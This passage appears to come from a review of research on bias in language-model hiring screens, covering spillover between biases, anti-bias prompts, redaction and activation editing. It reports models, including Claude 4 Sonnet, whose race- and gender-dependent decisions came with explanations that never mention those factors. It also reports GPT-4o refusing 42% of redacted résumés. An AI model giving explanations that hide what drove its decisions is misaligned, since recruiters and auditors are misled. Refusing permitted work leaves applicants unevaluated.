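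The test was StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotypical continuation is "He doesn't speak English", the anti-stereotypical one is "He went to college and is a teacher", and the unrelated one is "Dogs have funny tails". The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of the two sensible continuations to the unrelated one. A third score, called ICAT, combines them:

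ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The researchers mainly used ICAT to judge whether a model had become better or worse. The same drop in ICAT can have very different causes, as these invented figures show:

| | LMS | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 60 | 72.0 |
| More stereotyped, equally coherent | 90 | 64 | 64.8 |
| Equally stereotyped, less coherent | 81 | 60 | 64.8 |
| Less stereotyped, much less coherent | 72 | 55 | 64.8 |

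ICAT improved significantly on the targeted bias in 33 of 160 cases (20.6%). It worsened significantly on other biases in about 151 of 480 evaluations (31.5%), when chance alone should produce about 12. The paper doesn't report how often ICAT improved significantly on the other biases, but the average changes were mostly negative.

These results show that the interventions often harmed the models, but they are weaker evidence that reducing one bias worsened another. Interventions aimed at profession lowered the average ICAT for profession by 3.16 points. Interventions aimed at race lowered the average by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. A technique that lowers the score for the bias it targets has probably made the model worse in general.

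The stereotype scores support the same conclusion. BiasEdit lowered the score for the bias it targeted in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45.0% for the prompt instruction, 42.5% for activation patching and 35.0% for logit steering. A change with a random effect would lower the score about half the time, so the other three techniques did no better than chance. Chand and colleagues also counted every fall in the score as a success, even when it fell so far below 50 that the model had the opposite bias.

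When the researchers plotted the changes in stereotype scores alone, many interventions had reduced stereotyping for the bias they targeted but increased it for others. Loss of coherence cannot explain those cases, but the researchers did not report how many there were.

Religion had both the largest harmful and the largest beneficial spillovers. It had only 78 examples, compared with 976 for race, so a single changed answer moved its stereotype score by 1.3 points. The researchers acknowledge that the small sample may have exaggerated the spillovers.

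### Training on gender questions

Paraschou and colleagues used a method closer to what developers do. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions about gender fairly, then tested the models on all nine attributes in the BBQ benchmark.

A fair model has to decline to guess on BBQ's ambiguous questions and use the evidence on the disambiguated versions, which add enough information to settle the question.

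The researchers trained the models by direct preference optimisation, a common form of post-training. Each example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. Training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the original model, than the rejected answer does.

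They trained on 3,847 gender questions and kept 961 for testing. Each question has three possible answers, so they turned it into two pairs, each with the correct answer and one of the wrong ones. They treated 864 questions about transgender people as a separate attribute and left them out of training.

The table shows the change in accuracy on ambiguous questions, in percentage points. Asterisks mark changes significant at the 5% level.

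| Attribute | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (questions not used in training) | +10.8* | +19.8* | +0.6 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6* | +11.6* | +1.5* |
| Nationality | +4.2* | +3.3* | +3.1* |
| Transgender identity | +4.4* | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| Age | +1.9* | +6.4* | +8.4* |
| Religion | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.8* |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 | −0.8 | +1.2* |
| Disability | +2.2* | −4.0* | +4.2* |
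| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6* | −0.2 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0* | −14.3* | −2.4* |

(Two of Qwen's published baselines, for transgender identity and sexual orientation, conflict with other tables in the paper. The changes given here follow from those other tables.)

Results on physical appearance got worse in all three models, with p-values below 0.001. Llama's declines on disability and sexual orientation are less certain. They remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the 27 comparisons on untargeted attributes, but not after the stricter Bonferroni correction.

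An auditor who looked only at averages would have missed all of this, because accuracy on disambiguated questions rose for every attribute in every model. For physical appearance it rose by 25.1, 20.3 and 8.8 points, so the models seemed to have improved on that attribute by 3 to 6 points when both kinds of question were combined.

The average over ambiguous questions also hides the decline. The paper reports average gains of 2.81 points for Mistral, 3.68 for Llama and 2.93 for Qwen, but these averages include gender, even the questions used in training. Over the nine other attributes, the average gains are about 1.1, 0.3 and 2.1 points. Gender training therefore gave Llama almost no net benefit on ambiguous questions about other attributes.

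It is less clear that the models became more prejudiced about appearance. They named a person more often when they should have declined to answer, but accuracy counts this as an error whether or not the answer fits a stereotype. They also improved on disambiguated questions, which suggests that training made them more likely to give a definite answer. They learned when to decline on questions about gender but not on those about appearance. Measuring how many wrong answers matched the stereotype would have helped to separate guessing from bias.

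The experiment also lacks a control group of the same models given an equal amount of training on multiple-choice questions unrelated to gender. If accuracy on physical appearance had fallen by as much in that group, the cause would be this style of training and not the attempt to reduce gender bias. The researchers note that they trained and tested the models on similar formats, which makes it hard to separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about the format.

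### Overlap inside the model

According to Chand and colleagues, spillover may occur because models represent gender, race and religion in overlapping ways, so that a change to one affects the others. Models learn about all three from the same text, in which religion often appears with gender roles, ethnic identity and particular occupations.

Logit steering shows how this could work. The researchers compared the model's internal numbers for pairs such as "He is" and "She is" to find a gender direction v, scaled to a length of one. If h is the list of numbers for a text, the technique replaces it with

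h′ = h − (h · v)v

Suppose a later part of the model computes a judgement about religion as a weighted sum of the activations, w · h. The edit changes that sum by −(w · v)(h · v). If the judgement doesn't use the gender direction v, then w · v is zero and the sum stays the same. Otherwise, the judgement can shift either way. Overlap between the directions therefore predicts that the edit will have side effects, but not whether they will be harmful, which is consistent with the mixed results for religion. Chand and colleagues did not report how much their four directions overlapped, so this explanation is untested.

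### Correlated attributes

Researchers found spillover in simpler models before they looked for it in language models. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 mitigation methods on five datasets covering income, criminal reoffending, loan default and healthcare use. They aimed each method at one attribute, such as sex, and measured fairness on another, such as race. One of their three fairness measures was the TPR gap.

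Fairness on the other attribute got worse in 57.5% of cases on average, ranging from 22.5% to 88.3% depending on the method. A method with no real effect would make it slightly worse about half the time, so the share of cases with a large and statistically significant decline, 29.1%, is more informative.

One of the worst methods, reject option classification, changes only the decisions a model is least certain about. To help women, it approves the women in these uncertain cases and rejects the men. If a model favours both men and White people, its uncertain cases tend to be White women and non-White men, who each have one favoured trait and one disfavoured trait. The method then approves more White women and rejects more non-White men, which can narrow the gender gap while widening the race gap.

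Reducing one bias should worsen another less often when the same people are disadvantaged on both attributes, since helping one group then also helps the other. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between how closely two attributes were associated and how often mitigation caused harm. This evidence is weak because it comes from ten data points and the attributes in every dataset were almost unrelated.

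For résumés, the argument suggests that the attributes most at risk are those that affect different people from the ones mitigation is meant to help. A model trained to favour women might also treat pregnant applicants better, because they are women. There is no such reason to expect any benefit for Republicans or older men.

### Biases that had cancelled out

A gap can also grow when the underlying bias stays the same. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2022) shows that reducing an image model's reliance on one misleading shortcut can increase its reliance on others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows when this harms particular groups in a simple model that adds up the evidence for each decision.

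The same arithmetic applies to an imaginary résumé screener that approves anyone with a score above zero. A qualified applicant gets 2 points. A White-sounding name adds 2 points and a Black-sounding name subtracts 2. The screener also adds 3 points for women who are not pregnant and subtracts 3 for women who are.

| Qualified applicant | Score with name bias | Score without name bias |
|---|---|---|
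| White-sounding name, not pregnant | 7 (approved) | 5 (approved) |
| Black-sounding name, not pregnant | 3 (approved) | 5 (approved) |
| White-sounding name, pregnant | 1 (approved) | −1 (rejected) |
| Black-sounding name, pregnant | −3 (rejected) | −1 (rejected) |

If the four groups are the same size, the TPR gap on race falls from 50 points to zero, but the gap on pregnancy rises from 50 points to 100, even though the penalty for pregnancy has not changed. Pregnant women with White-sounding names had passed the screen only because the name bias offset that penalty.

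The outcome depends on how the developer removes the name bias. If the developer gave everyone the 2 points that White-sounding names receive, all four groups would be approved and both gaps would close.

Alavi proves that in this kind of model, removing a shortcut never makes the worst-treated group worse off, though it may make other groups worse off. In simulations with 19,200 combinations of shortcuts and groups, accuracy changed in the predicted direction 99.4% of the time. Image networks showed the same pattern. Nobody has tested whether a language model combines an applicant's name and pregnancy in such a simple way.

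### Fair on race, fair on gender, unfair in combination

Mitigation can also make unequal treatment harder to notice. Suppose 100 qualified applicants from each of four groups apply for a job, and a model accepts these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Black | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Both | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

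The TPR gap is zero for both race and gender, but White women and Black men are 20 percentage points less likely to be accepted than White men and Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a model passes both the race and gender tests even though it accepts every Black man and White woman and nobody else.

Ordinary mitigation could lead to the numbers in the table. If the model originally accepted only 50 of the 100 Black women and treated the other groups as shown, the race and gender gaps would each have been 20 points. A developer could close both gaps by raising the figure for Black women to 90. Black women would gain a great deal and nobody would lose, but White women and Black men would still be at a disadvantage that neither of the usual tests could detect.

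Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in later experiments, common mitigation methods often satisfied the requirement for each attribute separately while violating it for combinations of attributes. GPT-3.5's scores are an example from hiring, because a penalty for Black men nearly disappeared in the average for race.

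Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes difficult, since ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a large set of groups for the worst-treated one is computationally hard in the worst case, though standard machine learning methods can often do it. An auditor also has to limit which groups count, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of everyone it misjudged.

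### When other biases shrink too

Reducing one bias often reduces others. Training on gender questions improved all three models that Paraschou and colleagues tested on race, nationality and age, even when the question was ambiguous. Race and gender gaps have also moved in the same direction across generations of OpenAI's models, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of a common cause in post-training.

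In Chand and colleagues' experiment, BiasEdit produced the three largest reductions in biases it was not targeting. In two of these cases, the model also became more coherent. In the third, the model's language modelling score fell by more than 20%, so its stereotype score may have fallen only because it had become worse at telling sentences apart.

*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) tested a mitigation method on programs that a language model wrote for decisions such as housing and public benefits. The researchers had developed the method on other tasks and applied it without retraining to a set of tasks that included new attributes, such as religion and marital status. The share of biased programs fell from 60.0% to 54.4%, a difference of 18 programs out of 320, which could be due to chance.

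Developers can also target several biases together. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to unlearn stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion while keeping their other abilities. Whenever the stereotype score for one subject fell below 50, the method reversed the training for that subject to avoid overshooting. In Llama 3 8B, the four scores fell from between 65 and 75 to between 50 and 55, and the language modelling score dropped by 0.4 points, compared with 26 points with BiasEdit.

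Chen and colleagues found that three of the 11 methods they tested improved fairness across combinations of two attributes in at least 90% of cases. Targeting two attributes reduced accuracy by 2.4% on average, compared with 2.1% for one. Developers can therefore avoid trading one bias for another when they know which biases to target, but this doesn't help with biases they haven't thought of.

### From stereotype tests to hiring

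None of these experiments measured how mitigation aimed at race or gender changes a model's decisions about résumés. StereoSet measures which of two sentences a model finds more likely, and BBQ measures whether it makes unsupported assumptions about people in a story. A model could get worse on either and still screen applicants in the same way. Chand and colleagues also mention that StereoSet has been criticized for grammatical errors and for including "stereotypes" that may not reflect harmful biases. Neither StereoSet nor BBQ covers pregnancy or political affiliation.

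The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more coherence, so larger models may lose less, but a range of 1 to 7 billion parameters is too narrow to predict how today's leading models would respond.

The techniques used also limit what these studies can show. Subtracting a direction from a finished model is cruder than a developer's full post-training, which can include examples about many attributes and tests for damage during training. Seven of Chand and colleagues' ten models had not been trained to follow instructions, which may be why telling them to avoid stereotypes did so little. Paraschou and colleagues' training is more realistic, but it used questions about only one attribute, from one benchmark.

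There is therefore good evidence that narrow mitigation can make a model more biased on attributes it did not target, and that averages can hide this. The evidence on how often this happens in commercial models is weak, and it cannot show that sanitisation for race and gender caused Claude's gaps on pregnancy and political party. Researchers could test directly whether mitigation worsens other biases by training an open model until it had no race or gender gap in paired résumé tests, and measuring its TPR gaps on pregnancy, age and politics before and after. Training a second copy on résumés for as long, without trying to reduce bias, would show how much of the change came from the mitigation.

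## Anti-bias instructions, redacted résumés and edits inside the model

Employers who use a language model rarely have a say in how it was trained. If an audit finds a gap between groups, they can tell the model to ignore race and gender, remove names and other identity cues from the résumés, or, if they run the model themselves, alter its internal calculations. All three can bring the gap in a paired résumé test close to zero. That helps applicants only if the gap stays small with a different prompt or a different signal of the same attribute; otherwise, the model is still biased and the original test no longer detects it.

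### Instructions in a realistic prompt

Tamkin and colleagues found in 2023 that anti-bias instructions worked well on short, hypothetical decisions. The employer statement tested by Veldanda and colleagues closed most of Claude's pregnancy gap, but not its political party gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions still work when the prompt is more like one an employer would write.

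The researchers used 111 of the 120 information technology (IT) résumés from the 2023 experiment, leaving out nine very long ones, and signalled race and gender through names and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. Another, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, warned against both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the longest set out principles of fair hiring in three paragraphs. They averaged the results across the four instructions.

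With a simple prompt, the race gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the culture from the company's careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

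Asking these three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. The largest average gap was 12 points, and individual instructions produced gaps of up to 15 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

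Karvonen and Marks suspected that the gaps came from Meta's language about diversity, such as its wish for "as many different voices as we can get". They deleted every such phrase, but gaps of similar size remained. Details from General Motors, and from Palantir for a job in Texas, produced gaps in the same direction.

Part of the increase would have appeared even if the models' preferences had not changed. With the simple prompt, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, so few candidates were close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter. With the realistic prompt, they accepted 40% to 83%. If a model's internal scores follow a bell curve, a preference that produces a 2-point gap at Gemma-2's original acceptance rate of 95.2% would produce a 5.7-point gap at its new rate of 79.6%. The same calculation for Mistral increases a 2-point gap to only 3.6 points, far less than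 the measured 11. The company details therefore seem to have strengthened Mistral's preference as well as making it easier to detect.

Every average in the experiment comes from prompts with an anti-bias instruction, so the results show that the instructions did not prevent these gaps, but they don't show how large the gaps would have been without instructions. The error bars are also probably too narrow, because the researchers pooled results from the four instructions as if each had been tested on different résumés. If a résumé's results were perfectly correlated across instructions, the correct error bars would be twice as wide. Gaps of around 10 points would probably still be significant, but gaps of 2 or 3 points might not be.

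### Explanations that leave out race and gender

Reading a model's reasons may not reveal its bias to a recruiter. Karvonen and Marks examined the explanations from tests in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown significant gaps. They searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender.

They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length before answering. When told to accept only the top 10%, this model rejected almost everyone, so they relaxed the instruction to 20 interviews for 200 applicants, and the model accepted 39%. Its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates than for White and male ones. For 63 of the résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again the reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

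One of these résumés described a long career in military IT. The model accepted it under the name Tamika Williams, on the grounds that the core skills would transfer to a private company, but rejected it under the name Todd Baker, citing the mainly military experience as a weakness. Both explanations also criticised the résumé's format, and a recruiter who saw only one of them would have no reason to object.

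Some of the 63 changes may have been ordinary instability, in which case there was no influence of race or gender to report, but instability alone cannot explain a gap of 10 points. The candidate's identity affected many of these decisions without appearing in any explanation. This is an unverbalised bias, a kind that researchers now also search for automatically.

The model's internal calculations may reveal more than its explanations. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks estimated how much individual internal features contributed to the choice between yes and no. Models in which race and gender features were more prominent during the simple test seemed to have larger gaps in the realistic one. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not reliably predict which instructions would fail.

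### Instructions in Japan and across 98 occupations

An anti-bias instruction worked little better in Japanese. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* used 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare, converted into the rirekisho, Japan's standard résumé format. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. Versions with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average.

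The instruction told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. It reduced the women's advantage by an estimated 0.023 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. Even a reduction of 0.068 would close only about two-fifths of the gap. The advantage shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek but grew in Llama, which had shown no significant gap without the instruction. The study tested only one wording, so another might work better.

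A team at Bocconi University in Italy tested instructions on a much larger set of jobs. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, preregistered a plan to have language models write résumés for men, women and people of unstated gender, and then screen them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the resulting paper, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in PNAS on 16 November 2026. The paper's main experiment used 35,280 generated résumés for 98 occupations.

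Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian news report on the paper, lists the six models: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men and were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass a simulated first screening. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they had an advantage about as large as the 2.7% penalty. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero.

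Asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). An employer who used the second instruction to correct a 2.7% penalty against women would replace it with a much larger bias against men.

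Carrasco Farré also thinks earlier studies disagreed because opposite gaps cancelled out, but this can only be part of the explanation. Karvonen and Marks found a preference for women in IT, where most workers are men, and the models in the Japanese experiment favoured women as finance managers and doctors as well as nurses and secretaries. The Bocconi result is still a good reason to test an instruction on each occupation separately, because an instruction that appears to produce equal treatment on average may have had no effect.

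### Redaction and the cues it leaves

Redaction looks safer than an anti-bias instruction because a model cannot respond to a name it never receives. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested redaction with an OpenAI program that replaces personal names with a placeholder. The program found every name, and the women's advantage in this part of the analysis fell by 0.135 points from 0.139.

But redaction was almost certain to close the gap in this test, because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name and became identical once it was removed. Any remaining difference was noise, since the models gave identical prompts the same score only 83% of the time, even at a temperature of zero. The result confirms that the names caused the gap, but it doesn't show whether redaction works on résumés that also reveal gender in other ways, such as a real rirekisho, which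 includes a photograph. An employer who redacts names and then audits the system by changing names will always find equal treatment, because the system receives identical résumés.

GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter, so the researchers had to exclude the model from the analysis. If an employer's software counted a missing answer as a rejection, redaction would cause applicants to be rejected without being evaluated.

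Removing only some of the direct cues is less effective. In experiments on promotions, university admissions and loans reported in Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), most models selected women slightly more often than men. Deleting the field that stated gender, but leaving the candidates' names, reduced this preference without eliminating it. In Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* (2023), University of Melbourne researchers called it "near-impossible to gender-blind a CV" because gender affects how people talk, what they study and where they work.

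Karvonen and Marks showed that a single line on a résumé can be enough to create a racial gap. They added membership in a college's alumni technology network to anonymised résumés, using colleges of broadly similar standing from the same two cities. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown University and Emory University signalled a White one. When the prompt included Meta's company details, the open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges despite the anti-bias instructions.

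Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested several proxy cues together in Singapore. They collected 100 real job descriptions and had a language model write one neutral, nameless résumé for each. They made 40 variants of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. Each of these eight groups had five sets of cues. One set might include Mandarin and a robotics club, while another might include Tamil and classical Indian dance.

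The researchers first asked models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. The table shows how the F1 scores of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, changed as the researchers left more details on the résumé. A score of 1 means the model guessed correctly for every applicant.

| Details on the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
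| Languages and activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An applicant's languages were enough to reveal their ethnicity. Identifying gender took several weaker cues together, so a redaction program that judged each detail separately might leave them all in. Human volunteers who saw all four kinds of detail did equally well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

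Eighteen models then compared each variant with the neutral résumé, and separately scored every résumé from 1 to 100. The results show how often each of the eight groups won a comparison or reached the top score for a job. In both tests, the most and least successful groups were about 6 to 7 percentage points apart on average. Chance alone would produce some gap, so this figure is hard to interpret. The order of the groups is better evidence because it was similar across models, with Chinese men usually first and Indian and Malay applicants usually last. But every model saw the same five sets of cues for each group, which the researchers had deliberately based on stereotypes, so the order might change with other cues.

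The scores also changed with these details, regardless of which group they suggested. A model that ignored them would have given all 41 versions of a résumé the same score, but on average each group reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs. Asking the models for a short explanation slightly increased the average distance between groups in both tests, though the effect varied by model and was not statistically significant.

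To measure how much the wording alone reveals gender, the Bocconi researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from their generated résumés, then trained a program to identify the gender assigned to each applicant. It was right 81% of the time. According to Antipov, the models had more often described women as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties.

This figure measures stereotypes in the models' writing, because language models wrote these résumés after the researchers had told them the applicant's gender. It doesn't show how often an employer could identify a real applicant's gender, as Bot Mutiny also points out. *Bias in Bios* is better evidence for real texts, because some large TPR gaps remained after the researchers had deleted names, pronouns and titles. The Bocconi result matters most for applicants who let a model write their résumé,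 since the model may add a gender cue that doesn't come from their career. When the researchers supplied detailed information about education and experience, the men's and women's résumés became more alike, but the bias in scoring them remained.

### Cues that are also qualifications

An employer could also redact colleges, languages, clubs and hobbies. But many of these details are reasons to hire someone, and removing them can make the outcome less fair.

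Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants are suitable for a job that requires leadership experience. A biased model accepts all the White applicants but only 90 of the Black ones, so the true positive rates differ by 10 points. The employer then redacts names and every organisation that might reveal race. This removes the name bias, but it also removes the only evidence of leadership for 30 of the Black applicants, who gained it in a Black professional association, and for 5 of the White applicants. If the model rejects everyone without such evidence, the rates are now 70% for Black applicants and 95% for White applicants. The gap has grown to 25 points, although a paired test that changed only the names would show no gap.

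Replacing a résumé detail can lose less useful information than deleting it. For example, "president of a professional association with 200 members" hides the racial cue but keeps the evidence of leadership. College names are harder to replace because someone has to decide which colleges are equivalent, and that judgement may itself be biased.

Languages are the most difficult case. Tan and colleagues excluded job descriptions that required a particular language, so they argued that a fair model should ignore the languages on a résumé. In an additional test that changed only the listed language, the Chinese version won most often in all four models. But an employer in Singapore, where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, might value Mandarin without listing it as a requirement. The test therefore does not show whether the models favored Chinese applicants or applicants who could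 talk to more customers. An employer who needs Mandarin speakers has to leave the language on the résumé, even though it reveals ethnicity.

The researchers' argument about activities is stronger. A robotics club could be relevant to a technical job, but the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. If the models had been rewarding relevant skills, we would expect the order to depend more on the job.

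### Affine concept editing

An edit inside the model leaves the résumé intact and is meant to stop the model from using race or gender. It changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text. Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which sets every activation to a neutral value along the directions that correspond to race and gender.

They found the directions with the short decision scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues, not with résumés. For race, at each layer, they first calculated the average activation m₁ over texts about White people and m₂ over texts about Black people. They divided the difference by s, the standard deviation of each number in the list, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to a length of one:

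d = (m₁ − m₂) / (s + 0.0001)

u = d / |d|

The small constant only prevents division by zero. Next they found the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

b = ½ (m₁ · u + m₂ · u)

When the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

The term h · u is the activation's position along the race direction. Suppose the average positions are 12 for White people and 8 for Black people, so b is 10. Activations at 11.3 and 8.4 would both move to 10, while the rest of each activation would stay the same. The researchers also calculated a direction for gender and subtracted both corrections at every layer, for every piece of text.

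A simpler edit, called zero-ablation, sets every activation's position along the direction to zero instead of to the midpoint. In the example, that would shift the activation by 11.3, nearly three times the distance between the two groups, and could take it far outside the model's normal range. Karvonen and Marks found that zero-ablation was effective in Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect the cause is Gemma-3's unusually large activations.

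With affine concept editing, the race and gender gaps in the realistic tests were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked on the college test, even though its race direction came from texts that did not involve these colleges. This is the best evidence that the edit does more than disguise a name, and it suggests that the models had responded to the race implied by the colleges and not just to their prestige. According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan roughly halved the bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

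The edit does not erase everything a model has learned about race. Afterwards, two copies of a résumé have the same position along one direction but can still differ along others. Word embeddings similarly kept their gender stereotypes after researchers removed the most obvious gender direction. The race and gender corrections can also interfere slightly with each other unless the two directions are perpendicular. An auditor should count the discordant pairs after an edit as well as measure the average gap.

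### Costs of an edit

Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to measure how the edit affected general ability. They also compared acceptance rates before and after the edit. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | MMLU score | Acceptance rate, simple prompt | Acceptance rate, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 86.9 → 85.5 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
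| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 92.8 → 94.6 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

Mistral and Gemma-2 lose a negligible amount on MMLU, but the smaller Gemma-3 model loses nearly 4 points. The researchers attribute the changes in acceptance under the realistic prompt mainly to correcting the bias. That is plausible for Mistral, because lowering Black candidates' acceptance rate by 11 points to match White candidates' would reduce the average by 5.5 points, and closing the gender gap could account for the rest.

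Closing the race and gender gaps by accepting more White and male candidates cannot fully explain why Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising the rate for White candidates by 12 points, the largest average gap in the experiment, would add 6 points to the overall rate, and doing the same for men would add at most about 6 more. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general, which an employer with few interview places would notice.

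MMLU does not measure whether an edited model can still identify the better of two applicants. The acceptance rates do not measure this either, because all the résumés in the experiment came from IT workers. An employer would need to test the model before and after the edit on résumés that differ in their qualifications.

The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers. An employer or a company that sells screening software can apply it to an open model such as Gemma or Mistral, but only the developers of GPT and Claude could apply it to the models they offer through their ordinary services.

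Even with full access to the model, someone must first name the attribute and collect texts that differ in it. Karvonen and Marks did this for two races and two genders. A direction that separates Black from White applicants may not help a Malay applicant in Singapore, and it was not designed to protect a pregnant one. Editing it might even make other biases worse, since such edits can spill over. The researchers argue that if biases return so easily after developers have worked on them, biases that few people examine probably persist too. Their experiment did not test this. The instructions mentioned pregnancy and political orientation, but the researchers did not measure bias on either.

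## Finding biases on attributes that were not on the list

A paired résumé test covers only the attributes its designer thought of. Gao and colleagues' very large audit of 14 models changed only applicants' names, so it could not have found a penalty for pregnancy or religion. Reading a model's explanations does not solve the problem, because models can respond to race and gender without mentioning either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one language model to propose the attributes to test on another.

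### A model that proposes the attributes

The researchers looked for unverbalised biases by comparing two versions of each résumé, one that adds or strengthens an attribute and one that removes or weakens it. An attribute counts as an unverbalised bias if its effect, the difference between the two versions' acceptance rates, is significant by McNemar's test and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the discordant pairs, those in which the model accepts one version and rejects the other. Dismissing an attribute as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the résumé does not.

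The search has five steps:

1. A program sorts the résumés into ten groups of similar texts. A language model reads three from each group and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes the two versions of each résumé. Another checks whether they differ in anything else. This check removed 42% of the proposed attributes.
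3. The tested model judges the original résumés and explains its decisions. If it cites an attribute in more than 30% of these explanations, the program drops that attribute.
4. The tested model judges both versions of 200 résumés, and the program doubles the sample at each later stage. It drops attributes that the model cites too often in discordant pairs, and those with less than a 1% chance of becoming significant.
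5. The program reports the attributes that pass the significance test.

The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes. They also made the test stricter at early stages, where the limit for the p-value is

2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here t is the share of the résumés used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that matches the final limit. With 50 attributes, the final limit would be 0.001 and z would be 3.29. Halfway through the résumés, the limit on the p-value would be about 0.000003. These rules for stopping early saved about a third of the cost of testing everything.

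### Effects in seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 hiring inputs, each a résumé paired with the same software engineering job. The table gives the unverbalised biases in percentage points. A range means the program found the same bias with several wordings, for example by changing pronouns in one test and first names in another.

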